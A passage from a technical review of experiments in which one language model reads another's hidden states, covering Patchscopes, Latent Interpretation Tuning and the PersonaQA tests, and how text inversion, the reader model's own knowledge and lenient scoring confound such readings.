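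Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't report how often the two models agree when both simply read the passage, so there is no ceiling to compare 0.7 with. Both Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which may make them agree more often on passages from it and account for part of their higher score. The same-model tests used other models, so there is no score for Vicuna 7B or Pythia 6.9B reading its own states on this task, and the experiment can't measure a same-model advantage.

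### Which layers match

For both pairs, precision was higher when the source and reader layers were at similar depths, and also when the hidden state was patched into an early layer of the reader. Surprisal followed similar trends.

Later work found the diagonal in other models. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted linear maps from every layer of a shallower Qwen model to every layer of a deeper, separately trained one. The maps had the smallest errors between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds at the end. This would explain why Vicuna 7B's layers have counterparts in Vicuna 13B. If the larger model used its extra eight layers for something new, its early layers should match the smaller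 model's one for one, and its last few should have no match.

The pattern also appears without any map between models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each text and each layer, they found the ten other texts whose hidden states pointed in the most similar directions. They then measured how many of these neighbours two layers shared. Rotating a model's states doesn't change this measure, so it is unaffected by the arbitrary choice of axes that makes patching fail without a map.

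In one example, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Llama's layer 30 shared no neighbours with its own layer 10 but six with Gemma's layer 40. For that text, a layer had more in common with the corresponding layer of another company's model than with a distant layer of its own. Corresponding layers can sit at different relative depths. Layer 10 is 31% of the way through Llama's 32 layers, while layer 20 is 48% of the way through Gemma's 42. Wolfram and Schein describe the sequence of layers as stretched and squeezed to fit each model.

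Researchers now often use relative depth to choose layers. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), for example, pairs layers at similar relative depths before fitting affine maps from a small model to a larger one. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports that linear maps between a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size worked only near the top, and that accuracy changed abruptly with depth. But that test sends mapped states through the second model's output matrix, which favours late layers. It may therefore understate how useful mid-depth states could be to a reader model that still has many layers left to process them.

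The advantage of early reader layers is harder to account for, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues do not explain it. Inserting the state early gives the reader more layers to process it. But a least-squares map aimed at layer 3 of the reader learns to reproduce what layer 3 normally contains, which is probably little more than the current token and some nearby context. The fitting does not reward the map for keeping a next-word prediction that the source model had formed by layer 25. If the reader still names that word, either layer 3 contains more about the next word than expected, or the reader computes much of the answer itself.

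For longer descriptions, early insertion makes more sense because the inserted information has to reach later tokens, as in SelfIE. Csordás and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 70B worked on maths problems, skipping layers in the second half of the model for earlier tokens barely affected the computation for later tokens. A state inserted that late would probably have little influence on the words that follow. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends inserting the state at an earlier layer than the one it came from for open-ended descriptions.

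### Describing popular and obscure entities

The second experiment tested whether a larger reader gives better descriptions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. The source prompt contained only the subject's name. They copied the hidden state of the name's last token at each of the first ten layers and inserted it into the same-numbered layer of the reader. The inspection prompt gave one-line descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, then ended with a placeholder for the reader to describe.

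Patchscopes compared each description with the subject's short description on Wikipedia, using RougeL. This score finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines the fraction of the generated words it covers with the fraction of the reference words. If the reference is "American actor" and the model writes "American actor and rapper", the fractions are 2/4 and 2/2, which gives an F-score of 0.67. "Hollywood film star" would score zero, although it is a reasonable description. Rouge1, which ignores word order, and a comparison of sentence embeddings, which can give credit for paraphrases, showed similar trends.

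When the Vicuna models read their own states, the scores rose over roughly the first five layers and then slowly fell. Popular subjects scored much higher than rare ones. For both popular and rare subjects, Vicuna 13B's descriptions of Vicuna 7B's states were generally closer to Wikipedia than Vicuna 7B's own. In their blog post, Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the cross-model curve as "almost always above" the same-model one. They also write that cross-model patching "significantly enhances" the output, which is stronger than the paper's "generally improves". The paper gives no significance test for this comparison.

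This shows that the method can work when a different model reads the states through an affine map, and in this case that model did better than the one reading its own states. The improvement on rare subjects is especially useful evidence about the map. If the researchers also fitted the maps for this experiment on Pile passages, few of those passages can have mentioned the 200 most obscure subjects in PopQA, so the maps had little opportunity to memorise anything about those subjects.

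Vicuna 13B's extra layers may explain part of the improvement at the later of the ten layers. Inserting a state late lets the placeholder contaminate the reading, and layer 8 is a quarter of the way through Vicuna 7B but only a fifth of the way through Vicuna 13B. Vicuna 13B also has 32 layers left to process the state, against 24 for Vicuna 7B. Inserting every state at the first layer, as Hussein and colleagues later did with a single model, would remove most of this difference.

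### Why the larger Pythia model did not help

With the Pythia models, cross-model reading brought no such improvement, because the larger model was the weaker reader. Pythia 12B described its own states less well than Pythia 6.9B described its own, even though same-model reading needs no map. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Pythia 12B may favour producing output over processing its input.

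A larger model is therefore not always a "more capable" reader, since Vicuna 13B read Vicuna 7B's states better than Vicuna 7B did, but Pythia 12B failed to do the same for Pythia 6.9B. Capability here seems to depend on how well the reader can turn a state into a description in the requested format, and its score on its own states is a reasonable measure of that.

Pythia 12B's weakness as a reader is enough to explain the Pythia result, in which the source model did at least as well on its own states as another model did. Pythia 12B also did poorly on its own states, where it would have had any self-specific access and no mapping between models could lose information. The result therefore does not show that models have special access to their own states. The Vicuna result does not rule out such access either, because Vicuna 7B might have some that helps it less than Vicuna 13B's greater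 ability helps Vicuna 13B.

Comparing the models in both directions would separate these effects. Let $s(A \to B)$ be the score when model $B$ reads model $A$. The useful quantity is

$$[\,s(7\mathrm{B} \to 7\mathrm{B}) + s(13\mathrm{B} \to 13\mathrm{B})\,] - [\,s(7\mathrm{B} \to 13\mathrm{B}) + s(13\mathrm{B} \to 7\mathrm{B})\,]$$

Each model appears once as source and once as reader in both brackets. If the effects are additive, this cancels any differences in the two models' reading ability and in how informative their states are. Any benefit from self-reading remains, plus whatever the maps lose. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report three of these four readings for Vicuna. They don't report Vicuna 7B reading Vicuna 13B, which would have had little practical use if the aim was a better reader.

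### Better descriptions and faithful ones

The comparison with Wikipedia measures whether a description is true of the subject, not whether it is true of the hidden state. The two can differ, particularly in the early layers that this experiment examines. When Vicuna 13B read its own states for "Diana, Princess of Wales", it described a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, a royal title at layer 4, and Diana herself only at layer 6. If the state at layer 2 encodes only "Wales", then "country in the United Kingdom" is the faithful description, even though it scores close to zero against the Wikipedia entry for Diana. A reader model that guessed Diana from partial evidence would score higher but hide the process the researchers wanted to observe.

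A larger model is probably better at such guesses. It may well name Diana from a state that encodes only "Princess of Wales". Readings of the token "Smith" suggest how much the reader's habits can affect the answer. At layer 1 of "Will Smith", Vicuna 13B described the Smithsonian and Pythia 12B described the gunmaker Smith & Wesson. Each model was reading its own state, so the difference could come from the states, from the way each model tends to continue "Smith", or from both. When one model reads another's state, a researcher can't tell from such an answer which model the association came from.

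Knowledge overlap raises the same problem, and a larger model usually stores more information about a subject like Diana. Text inversion could also easily produce a good score here, because the source text is only a name. The paper lacks a simple baseline that puts the name itself in the inspection prompt and has Vicuna 13B describe the subject. If that baseline scored as well as the best patched states, the experiment would show that the name passes from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B, but not that any of Vicuna 7B's knowledge does.

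Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that a larger model can decode information from a smaller model's states when both belong to one family, and that this can make the descriptions more expressive. They don't claim that every detail in a description comes from the source state, and their general caveat about the layers after insertion also applies here. They also don't treat the result as a test of whether the two models share coordinates or whether a model has special access to its own states. Hussein and colleagues call it surprising that an affine map is enough even within a family, and they leave open whether more complex maps could connect models from different families.

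## Llama 3.1 read by Ministral: patching across model families

The Vicuna and Pythia readers came from the same families as their sources. Millicent Li and colleagues tested a reader from a different family, using Mistral's Ministral 8B Instruct to read the hidden states of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Ministral did much worse than Llama did at reading Llama's states. The experiment was a minor part of their paper, and most of the details needed to interpret the failure are in the appendix.

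### The two methods

The test used the same six kinds of factual question as the self-reading experiments. Llama processed a short passage that mentioned the subject of the question. The researchers copied hidden states from layer 15 of Llama's 32 layers and inserted them at the first of Ministral's 36 layers. A reading counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 tokens.

For Patchscopes, they inserted one state, from the passage's last token, through a trained affine map. For the second method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced in *LatentQA*, they inserted the states of all the tokens. In LIT, researchers give the source model an instruction, such as to adopt a persona, followed by a message, and keep the message's hidden states. They then insert those states into the reader and fine-tune it to answer questions about the instruction.

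Patchscopes gives a model an input unlike anything in its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents LIT's fine-tuning as the remedy. For LIT, Pan and colleagues used a copy of the source model as the reader. Millicent Li's team used Ministral instead and trained it directly on Llama's hidden states. They didn't need a separate map between the models because both happen to have hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

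| Question | Items | Patchscopes, Llama reads | Patchscopes, Ministral reads | LIT, Llama reads | LIT, Ministral reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country a dish comes from | 36 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

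On the sixth kind of question, currencies (128 items), LIT accuracy fell from 0.78 with Llama reading to zero with Ministral reading. Ministral got 0.13 with Patchscopes. Across all six, Llama's Patchscopes scores on its own states ran from 0.04 to 0.22. (The LIT scores for Llama in the table are for layer 15, like the others. The version of the paper published at the conference ICML in 2026 prints averages over layers 1 to 15 in their place, which run from 0.41 to 0.84.)

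### Patchscopes scores near the floor

If Llama gets only 4% of constellations right from its own states, no other reader can do more than 4 points worse. In general,

$$s(\text{Llama} \to \text{Llama}) - s(\text{Llama} \to \text{Ministral}) \le s(\text{Llama} \to \text{Llama})$$

so a same-model advantage can't be larger than the self-reading score. This is a *floor effect*: the test is so hard that even a large difference in ability would barely show. Ministral actually did better than Llama on constellations, but by about 14 correct answers to 7, and the two tied on products.

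The difference on athletes' positions, 11% against 1%, is too large to be sampling noise with 1,344 items, but it may have nothing to do with reading the hidden states. A model that always answered "pitcher" would get some items right, and one that defaulted to a rarer position would get almost none. The comparison doesn't include a control with shuffled states, which would show how much of the 11% comes from such default answers.

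Llama scored so low partly because it had only one attempt per item. In the self-reading experiments, a correct answer from any insertion layer counted, and Llama scored 73% on athletes' sports, compared with 22% here. But counting any correct answer also counts lucky guesses. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one of 32 attempts would be right 81% of the time. Li and colleagues tested for this on the favourite sports of invented people by prompting Llama 32 times with no hidden state. It got 19%, compared with 24% for Patchscopes. It would be better to choose one insertion layer on a separate set of questions and then use only that layer.

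Ministral also had an affine map, while Llama read its own layer-15 states at its first layer without one. The map includes a fixed added vector, and Pepper and colleagues found that adding such a vector helps a great deal even when a model reads its own states. Llama's scores may therefore understate how well it can read its own states.

The map from Llama to Ministral may have had a worse problem. Li and colleagues say they trained it on part of the LatentQA data, but don't report how well it fits or how they paired tokens between two models that split text differently. If they trained it to match Ministral's own states at the first layer, then, as with the Vicuna maps aimed at early layers, the training would have done little to preserve the information Llama had computed by layer 15.

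### What Ministral received before its LIT test

The LIT comparison is well clear of the floor. Llama averaged 61% over the six kinds of question and Ministral 8%.

Ministral failed to read Llama's hidden states even though it could learn to read its own. After LIT training on its own layer-15 states, it scored between 40% and 80% on the six tasks, with an average of 63%. It could also answer most of the questions directly, scoring 68% when given just the passage and the question. Pythia 12B probably failed because it was a poor reader in general, but that doesn't explain Ministral's failure on Llama's states.

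We would expect this failure if models had self-specific access. But Ministral had more to learn than the Llama reader did from the same LatentQA data and hyperparameters. The Llama reader only had to learn to answer questions from inserted states, while Ministral also had to learn to translate from Llama's coordinates. Li and colleagues added the code for Ministral to Pan's implementation themselves, and they mention no separate step to align the two models' coordinates and no tuning for the cross-family case. They say that the failure may be due to "inadequate training on our part", and they don't claim that reading across families is impossible.

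LIT training does not seem to have helped Ministral on factual questions. Its average was 8% with both LIT and Patchscopes, even though LIT gave it the state of every token. But it did better on questions like those in its training data. Asked how the assistant would express itself, Ministral answered that it would be creative and artistic, "focusing on the beauty of patterns". The expected answer mentioned creative and visual ways, with metaphors from art and design. Another expected answer was about making the user feel paranoid, and Ministral described playing on the user's fears to heighten their anxiety. Nobody could guess either answer from the question alone, so some information had passed from Llama to Ministral.

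These two examples may come from the training set. The Llama reader's answer to the first question matches the expected one almost word for word, including a phrase about little details creating a bigger picture, so it looks memorised. Even so, Ministral must have identified which example it was given.

A likely explanation is that LatentQA taught Ministral to read only some of the directions in Llama's hidden states. Its questions cover topics such as personas and goals, so the training states vary a lot in tone and intention. They probably gave Ministral little chance to learn which direction stands for Japan or for ice hockey. The Greek steering vector that failed to transfer between Gemma models may have had the same problem. Llama doesn't have this problem with its own states because its layers already respond to those directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists the generality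 of what the reader learns as a weakness of LatentQA. Later work with trained adapters got much better results across families, which is easier to explain if Ministral's problem was its training.

### A different model that did recover the text

The best evidence on this point comes from another experiment in the same paper, on text inversion. Li and colleagues trained both Ministral itself and T5-Base, an older and much smaller Google model with a different architecture, to reconstruct a passage from a single Ministral hidden state, taken from the last token at layer 15. Ministral, without any extra training, then answered the factual questions from each reconstruction.

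| Question | Ministral reconstructs | T5-Base reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Country a dish comes from | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's position | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Company behind a product | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Star's constellation | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Both averages are about 22%, so the same-model advantage is close to zero. This is a cross-model comparison, although Li and colleagues don't present it as one. They took the training text from a collection of 8.8 million web passages, which covers far more subjects than LatentQA. T5-Base did as well as Ministral even though they stopped its training after two days, before it had converged.

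The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Ministral, because earlier research found that T5's type of architecture is better at reconstructing text from a single vector. It also tests only recovery of the input text, so it wouldn't detect any special access Ministral has to something else, such as its own confidence. But the six factual tasks need only the text, as the text-only scores show. **Special access is therefore a poor explanation for the LIT gap**, since a reader from another family can evidently learn to recover this kind of information with enough suitable training data.

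### What the wrong answers preserve

Li and colleagues chose the four factual readings in the appendix because they were failures. They add that most of Ministral's outputs were far from the correct answer.

- For a passage about paella, the LIT-trained Ministral answered that "the dish" comes from Japan. The question hadn't mentioned food.
- For a passage about a battalion that gave up a place called Pho Lai, it named Australia as the home of a new species of butterfly.
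- For Sony's DualShock game controllers, Ministral with Patchscopes described a fictional company in the video game *Half-Life 2*.
- For the iPhone 4s, it described the National Cash Register Company of Dayton, Ohio.

In the paella and DualShock examples, Ministral identifies the general subject but gets the specific item wrong. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a pattern, but a poor map would plausibly produce this kind of error. The broad distinction between food and video games affects many texts, so even a little training data should be enough for the map to capture it, while distinguishing paella from sushi requires much finer detail.

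Llama's own LIT readings were also marked wrong on two of these passages, for reasons that have little to do with its hidden states. It placed paella's origin in the Balearic Islands, but the expected answer was Spain. For the battalion, it repeated the passage almost word for word and ran out of tokens before naming a country. The expected answer was Vietnam, apparently because the data set took "Pho" to be the noodle soup. Llama had clearly recovered the text, but Ministral had not, so Ministral failed before reaching any step that would need insight into Llama's reasoning.

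If two readers disagree on a factual question, the expected answer shows which one is right. An open question about a model's goals or tone often has no such answer. Li and colleagues ask what a researcher should conclude when two readers describe the same state differently, but they don't answer the question.

### Four families at 1 to 3 billion parameters

In 2026, an independent researcher about four weeks into the field ran a smaller test that measures what transfers between model families without asking any model to write a description. The test used Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B. The researcher first compared five pairs of models on 10,000 texts using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when texts with similar hidden states in one model also have similar states in the other. Rotating a model's states doesn't change the score.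 The researcher used a version of CKA that corrects for its known upward bias.

The two Llama models scored 0.91 at their best-matching layers and 0.61 on average over all pairs of layers. The four cross-family pairs had best scores of 0.18 to 0.22 and averages of 0.05 to 0.11. None of the 500 trials with shuffled texts reached the observed scores.

In the second step, the researcher fitted linear maps on the same general text, but only between the two Llamas and between one cross-family pair, Gemma and Qwen. The researcher then tested simple classifiers trained on one model on states mapped from the other. Between the Llamas, a classifier for sports news was right 97% of the time, compared with 98.6% without a map. Between Gemma and Qwen, it was right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier for toxic language was right 74% of the time between the Llamas and 64% between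 Gemma and Qwen, and one for the sentiment of film reviews did no better than chance between Gemma and Qwen. The researcher concluded that models from different families share broad features of language and topic, but too little for detailed auditing, which is consistent with Ministral's "dish" from Japan.

The maps may cause some of the weakness. When the researcher fitted the Gemma–Qwen map on the news articles, accuracy on sports news fell from 71% to 50%, although fitting a map on the same kind of text as the test should improve accuracy. The map has about 3.5 million parameters, so perhaps there were too few articles to fit it well.

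The cross-family result for next-token prediction looks even worse, but it probably reveals very little about the hidden states. A classifier for the 500 most common shared tokens scored only 4.9% through the Gemma–Qwen map, while mapping between the Llamas kept 93% of the larger model's accuracy. The researcher put the ceiling for the cross-family pair at 10.3%, which is how often the two models agreed when they had the same context. That ceiling is suspiciously low, because without a map the Gemma classifier was right 67% of the time and the Qwen one 75%, and two classifiers that accurate on the same examples must agree at least 42% of the time. The most likely cause is that the two tokenizers misaligned the paired positions, which makes the 4.9% another lower bound.

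The researcher acknowledges that the models are small, that only one cross-family pair got a map, and that similarity might increase with size. Sudakov and colleagues had more success across families with models of up to 8 billion parameters, but their main test only required picking the right prompt from 300.

Even a map that fits well between two models' hidden states may not be enough for transfer to work. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass an intermediate reasoning state from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M. Their linear layer learned a strong map between the two models' normalised states, but the transfer failed. Both models belong to the same family, so a difference between families can't explain the failure.

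## Facts that only one of the two models knows: the PersonaQA experiments

Llama and Ministral differ in their coordinates, their training text and the facts they have learned, any of which could explain why one fails to read the other. In the main part of the same paper, Millicent Li and colleagues isolate the effect of the reader's knowledge. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on invented facts and tested whether a reader without those facts recovered them from the copy's hidden states. Unlike the rotated twin, which differs from its original only in its coordinates, the fine-tuned copy has different knowledge in much the same coordinates.

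### What a reader can answer from text alone

The older questions, on topics such as currencies and athletes, are a poor test of reading hidden states, because Llama scored 64% from the text alone, the same as LIT scored from the hidden states. Patchscopes scored 38%, but 49% in a rerun in the paper's appendix, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The inversion test supports the same conclusion. Llama again answered 64% of the questions when given passages reconstructed from all the tokens' states, so the states still held nearly everything in the text that was relevant to the questions.

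LIT's small lead over the text-only model on athletes remains unexplained. It doesn't seem to come from LIT's LatentQA training. When Li and colleagues gave Llama that training with text in place of hidden states, its accuracy on athletes' sports from the rebuilt passages was only 39%, compared with 76% for the ordinary chat model.

Questions like these can show whether a model removes information about its input during processing, but not whether it adds any, because the reader model may have learned the answer in its own training. To detect added information, a researcher needs facts that the source model has learned, the reader model hasn't, and the input text doesn't mention.

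### Seventy-two invented people

PersonaQA describes 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in all. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama 3.1 8B (the version before Meta's chat training) on these texts to make the source model. To read its hidden states, Patchscopes used a Llama with no extra training and LIT used the LatentQA-trained Llama. Neither reader model had been trained on the biographies.

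There are three versions, each with its own source model:

- In the stereotyped version, called simply PersonaQA, the attributes suit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and plays cricket.
- PersonaQA-Shuffled deals the same attributes out to different people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and his sport is skiing.
- PersonaQA-Fantasy invents the answers as well as the people. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

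For each person, the source model processed "My name is" followed by the name, and the reader completed a phrase such as "The country of origin for x", with the source's hidden state in place of x. The name is the only information about the person in the source's prompt, so text inversion can recover at most the name. If the reader recovers the name and adds its own associations, it should do well on the stereotyped version, do badly on the shuffled one and get nothing right on the fantasy one. It should do about equally well on all three if it extracts the source's facts from the hidden state.

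The fantasy source model had learned its facts reasonably well. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly with text such as "x is from", it scored 92% on music genres, 86% on countries and between 50% and 68% on the other four attributes. A Llama model without the fine-tuning scored zero on all six attributes.

### Readers report the stereotype

Patchscopes and LIT both scored 0.00 on every fantasy attribute. Li and colleagues repeated the test with Ministral as both source and reader, and the scores again rounded to zero. In the few hits Patchscopes had with Ministral, the answer appeared only inside a longer, unrelated word.

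On the shuffled version, LIT scored no more than 8% on food, drink, music, sport and board games. Patchscopes did better on sports (24%) and board games (27%), but more because of the scoring than the hidden states. The reader models still produced answers about these people, and those answers tended to match the stereotype. The table shows how often each reading matched the *stereotyped* answer, first for a source model that had learned the stereotypes and then for one that had learned the shuffled facts.

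| Attribute | Text only | Patchscopes, stereotyped source | Patchscopes, shuffled source | LIT, stereotyped source | LIT, shuffled source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

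Patchscopes gave almost the same results whatever the source had learned. LIT named the stereotyped country 94% of the time when the source had learned a contradictory one, but only 72% of the time when it had learned the stereotyped one. If the reader were finding the learned country in the hidden state, the second score should have been higher. The simplest explanation is that the reader recovers a name like Mohammad Aziz, or at least the part of the world it suggests, and guesses a country such as Pakistan from that. Claude had chosen each country because it seemed to fit the name, so another language model can make the same guess.

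High scores on the stereotyped facts don't by themselves show that LIT read information from inside the source model. LIT doubled the text-only score on countries for Llama, and for Ministral it scored 100% against 3%, but with the shuffled facts Ministral's 100% fell to 1%. The text-only score is low largely because chat models often refuse to answer or use up the 20 tokens allowed on a preamble, so a reader may beat the text-only model just by answering more briefly.

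Answers can also come from the inspection prompt. Given the states for a passage about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, the LIT reader's output rejected a hesitant suggestion that the currency was the forint, but agreed when the prompt said that the currency must be the shekel. One seemingly harmless change of wording also cut performance by as much as 60% on questions about where a dish comes from.

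### How far fine-tuning moved the hidden states

Li and colleagues gave neither reader a map, assuming that the fine-tuned source still uses its parent's coordinates. If fine-tuning had rotated the source's hidden states, a reader without a map would fail however much it knew, and the zeros would be weak evidence about its knowledge. Li and colleagues don't report how far the states moved. The training was substantial, at about 11,000 updates (36,000 texts, ten passes, 32 texts per update), but the learning rate was low.

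A direct check would be to run the source and its parent on the same ordinary text and compare their states layer by layer. If a map fitted between the two sets of states were close to the identity, the coordinates would have stayed the same.

The scores are indirect evidence about whether the coordinates changed. If the states had been randomly rotated, they would look like noise to the LIT reader, and it could hardly name the stereotyped country 94% of the time. Text inversion also worked on the stereotyped version. Text rebuilt from the states of all the tokens gave the same six scores as the original text, to two decimal places, so the rebuilt text must nearly always have contained the right name. If Li and colleagues used the inversion model they had trained on ordinary Llama states, this is good evidence that the coordinates barely changed. Similarly, Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*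 reports that readers trained only on an original model could still answer questions about the states of fine-tuned copies.

All of this evidence concerns information that the parent could already represent, such as names and the regions they suggest. Fine-tuning might leave the directions for that information unchanged and store the new facts along directions that the parent never used. The source's later layers would have learned to produce "Veloria" from such a direction, but the parent's would not. That would be a difference in coordinates limited to the new facts. It is hard to say how this differs from a difference in knowledge, because a language model's knowledge of a fact consists partly of having layers that respond to the right direction.

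The shuffled version is a better test than the fantasy one in this respect, because the reader model already has a direction for France and can write the word. To get "Veloria" right, it would have to spell a word it had never seen.

### Teaching the reader the facts

If the answers come from the reader model, training it on the facts should raise the scores, whether or not the source model was trained on them. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways.

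The first test used the shuffled facts and followed the set-up of the original Patchscopes experiment on describing entities. In that set-up, the source processes only a name, and each state goes into the same-numbered layer of the reader. The accuracies below are averages over the six attributes.

| Source | Reader | Accuracy across layers 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct | Llama Instruct | 0.01–0.03 |
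| Llama with the shuffled facts | Llama Instruct | 0.02–0.03 |
| Llama with the shuffled facts | Llama with the shuffled facts | 0.19–0.35 |

(In one place the paper's prose describes the middle pairing with the roles reversed. The table and its caption agree on the order given here.)

Training the source on the facts made no difference unless the reader had been trained on them too. In the last row a model reads its own states, so the gap of about 30 points is also a same-model advantage, between models whose coordinates are probably close. The gap could reflect self-specific access, but knowledge overlap explains it just as well, because the model reading itself was trained on the facts and Llama Instruct wasn't. Separating the two explanations would require the reader trained on the shuffled facts to read a source that wasn't, and the table doesn't include that pairing.

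Self-reading accuracy was highest at layer 5 (35%) and fell to 19% by layers 9 and 10. This decline gives some support to the explanation that the reader receives a name and looks up the facts itself, because later insertion leaves it fewer layers for the lookup. If the facts were already in the states and the reader only had to put them into words, later layers should do at least as well, since the source has had more layers to retrieve the facts. However, contamination from the placeholder also gets worse with later insertion and could produce the same decline.

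The second test does include a source that lacks the facts. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy set for this test, with 200 people and up to ten possible answers per attribute. In one case, they trained the source on all 200 people and the reader on 160, then tested the reader on the other 40. In the other case, they trained only the reader on the fantasy facts. The table gives the Patchscopes scores for both cases and how well each fine-tuned model recalled facts from its own training when asked directly.

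| Attribute | Patchscopes, both models trained on the facts | Patchscopes, only the reader trained | Source's own recall | Reader's own recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

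The averages are 35% when both models had trained on the facts and 37% when only the reader had. With 40 people, a single score near 35% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the differences between the two columns are too small to mean much. Training the source on the facts had no visible benefit. Country had the lowest score in both cases, and the source can't have been responsible when only the reader had trained on the facts. The reader recalled countries worst of all the attributes, even for people it had trained on.

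Li and colleagues conclude that readers often report their own knowledge instead of the source's. The shuffled results support this well, because the readers gave specific answers that suited the name and contradicted what the source had learned. The scores around 35% when both models had trained on the facts need a different explanation, because the reader had never seen the 40 test people and so had no knowledge of them to report. It had learned which answers were possible from the other 160 people.

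### Thirty-two attempts at each question

Knowing the possible answers helps a good deal under the Patchscopes scoring rule, which accepts a correct answer from any of the reader's 32 insertion layers. (One passage in the appendix also counts a hit from any source layer, which would allow hundreds of attempts.) If there are ten equally likely answers and the reader guesses at random each time, the chance of at least one hit is

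$$1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$$

A reader that extracted no information from the state could therefore score 97%. The actual scores are much lower, presumably because real outputs are far from independent. The same state inserted at neighbouring layers tends to produce the same words.

We can also do the calculation without assuming independence. Suppose the reader's 32 outputs contain $k$ different answers, and these don't depend on the person. If ten answers are equally likely to be correct, the chance that the correct one is among the reader's $k$ answers is $k/10$. An average score of 35% then requires only three or four different answers per question. A reader that cycled through the same few sports for every person would therefore reach the observed scores without using any information from the hidden states.

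Trained readers sometimes behave like this. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), an Activation Oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from states recorded before the source model began writing it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The paper names text inversion and the reader's own knowledge as the two main confounds. On three tasks where inversion couldn't help, the oracles did no better than chance or only slightly better.

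Two controls in Li's paper show how much the rule contributes to the shuffled scores. The first scores readings from the source model that had learned the stereotypes against the shuffled answers, which that model never learned. The second is the test with 32 prompts and no hidden state, run on all six attributes instead of just sports.

| Attribute (scored against the shuffled answers) | Patchscopes, source learned them | Patchscopes, source never learned them | 32 attempts without a hidden state |
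|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Food | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Music genre | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Sport | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The first two columns never differ by more than 2 points. The 27% on board games, which was significantly better than a single text-only attempt, therefore does not come from what the source had learned about these people. The attempts without hidden states score a little lower, which Li and colleagues attribute to the chat model's wordiness. The control with the other source doesn't have that problem, because both columns use the same reader and scoring.

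In the fantasy results, the rule does not inflate the zeros for untrained readers, because a reader that was never trained on the word "Veloria" will not produce it even in 32 attempts. But a comparison between two inflated scores is less sensitive than it looks. If guessing already gets 37% of the questions right, facts in the source's states can raise the score only on the remaining 63%.

### Whether the hidden state contained the fact

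If the reader model misses a fact, the hidden state may not have contained it, because the state came from the last token of "My name is" plus a name. The source model can predict the next word without retrieving this person's favourite drink, and can retrieve it later, when a text mentions drinks. Li and colleagues chose the prompt because it never appeared in the training texts, which keeps the comparison between methods fair but makes it less certain that the state contains the facts.

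To find out, they trained a linear probe for each attribute on the larger fantasy set, using the source model's hidden state for the last token at layer 15. They trained the probes on 160 people and tested them on the other 40. Accuracy averaged 25%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten answers.

Some of the facts were therefore in the states. A rough calculation shows how many. If the probe could read a fraction $q$ of the facts and guessed the rest, then

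$$q + 0.1\,(1 - q) = 0.25$$

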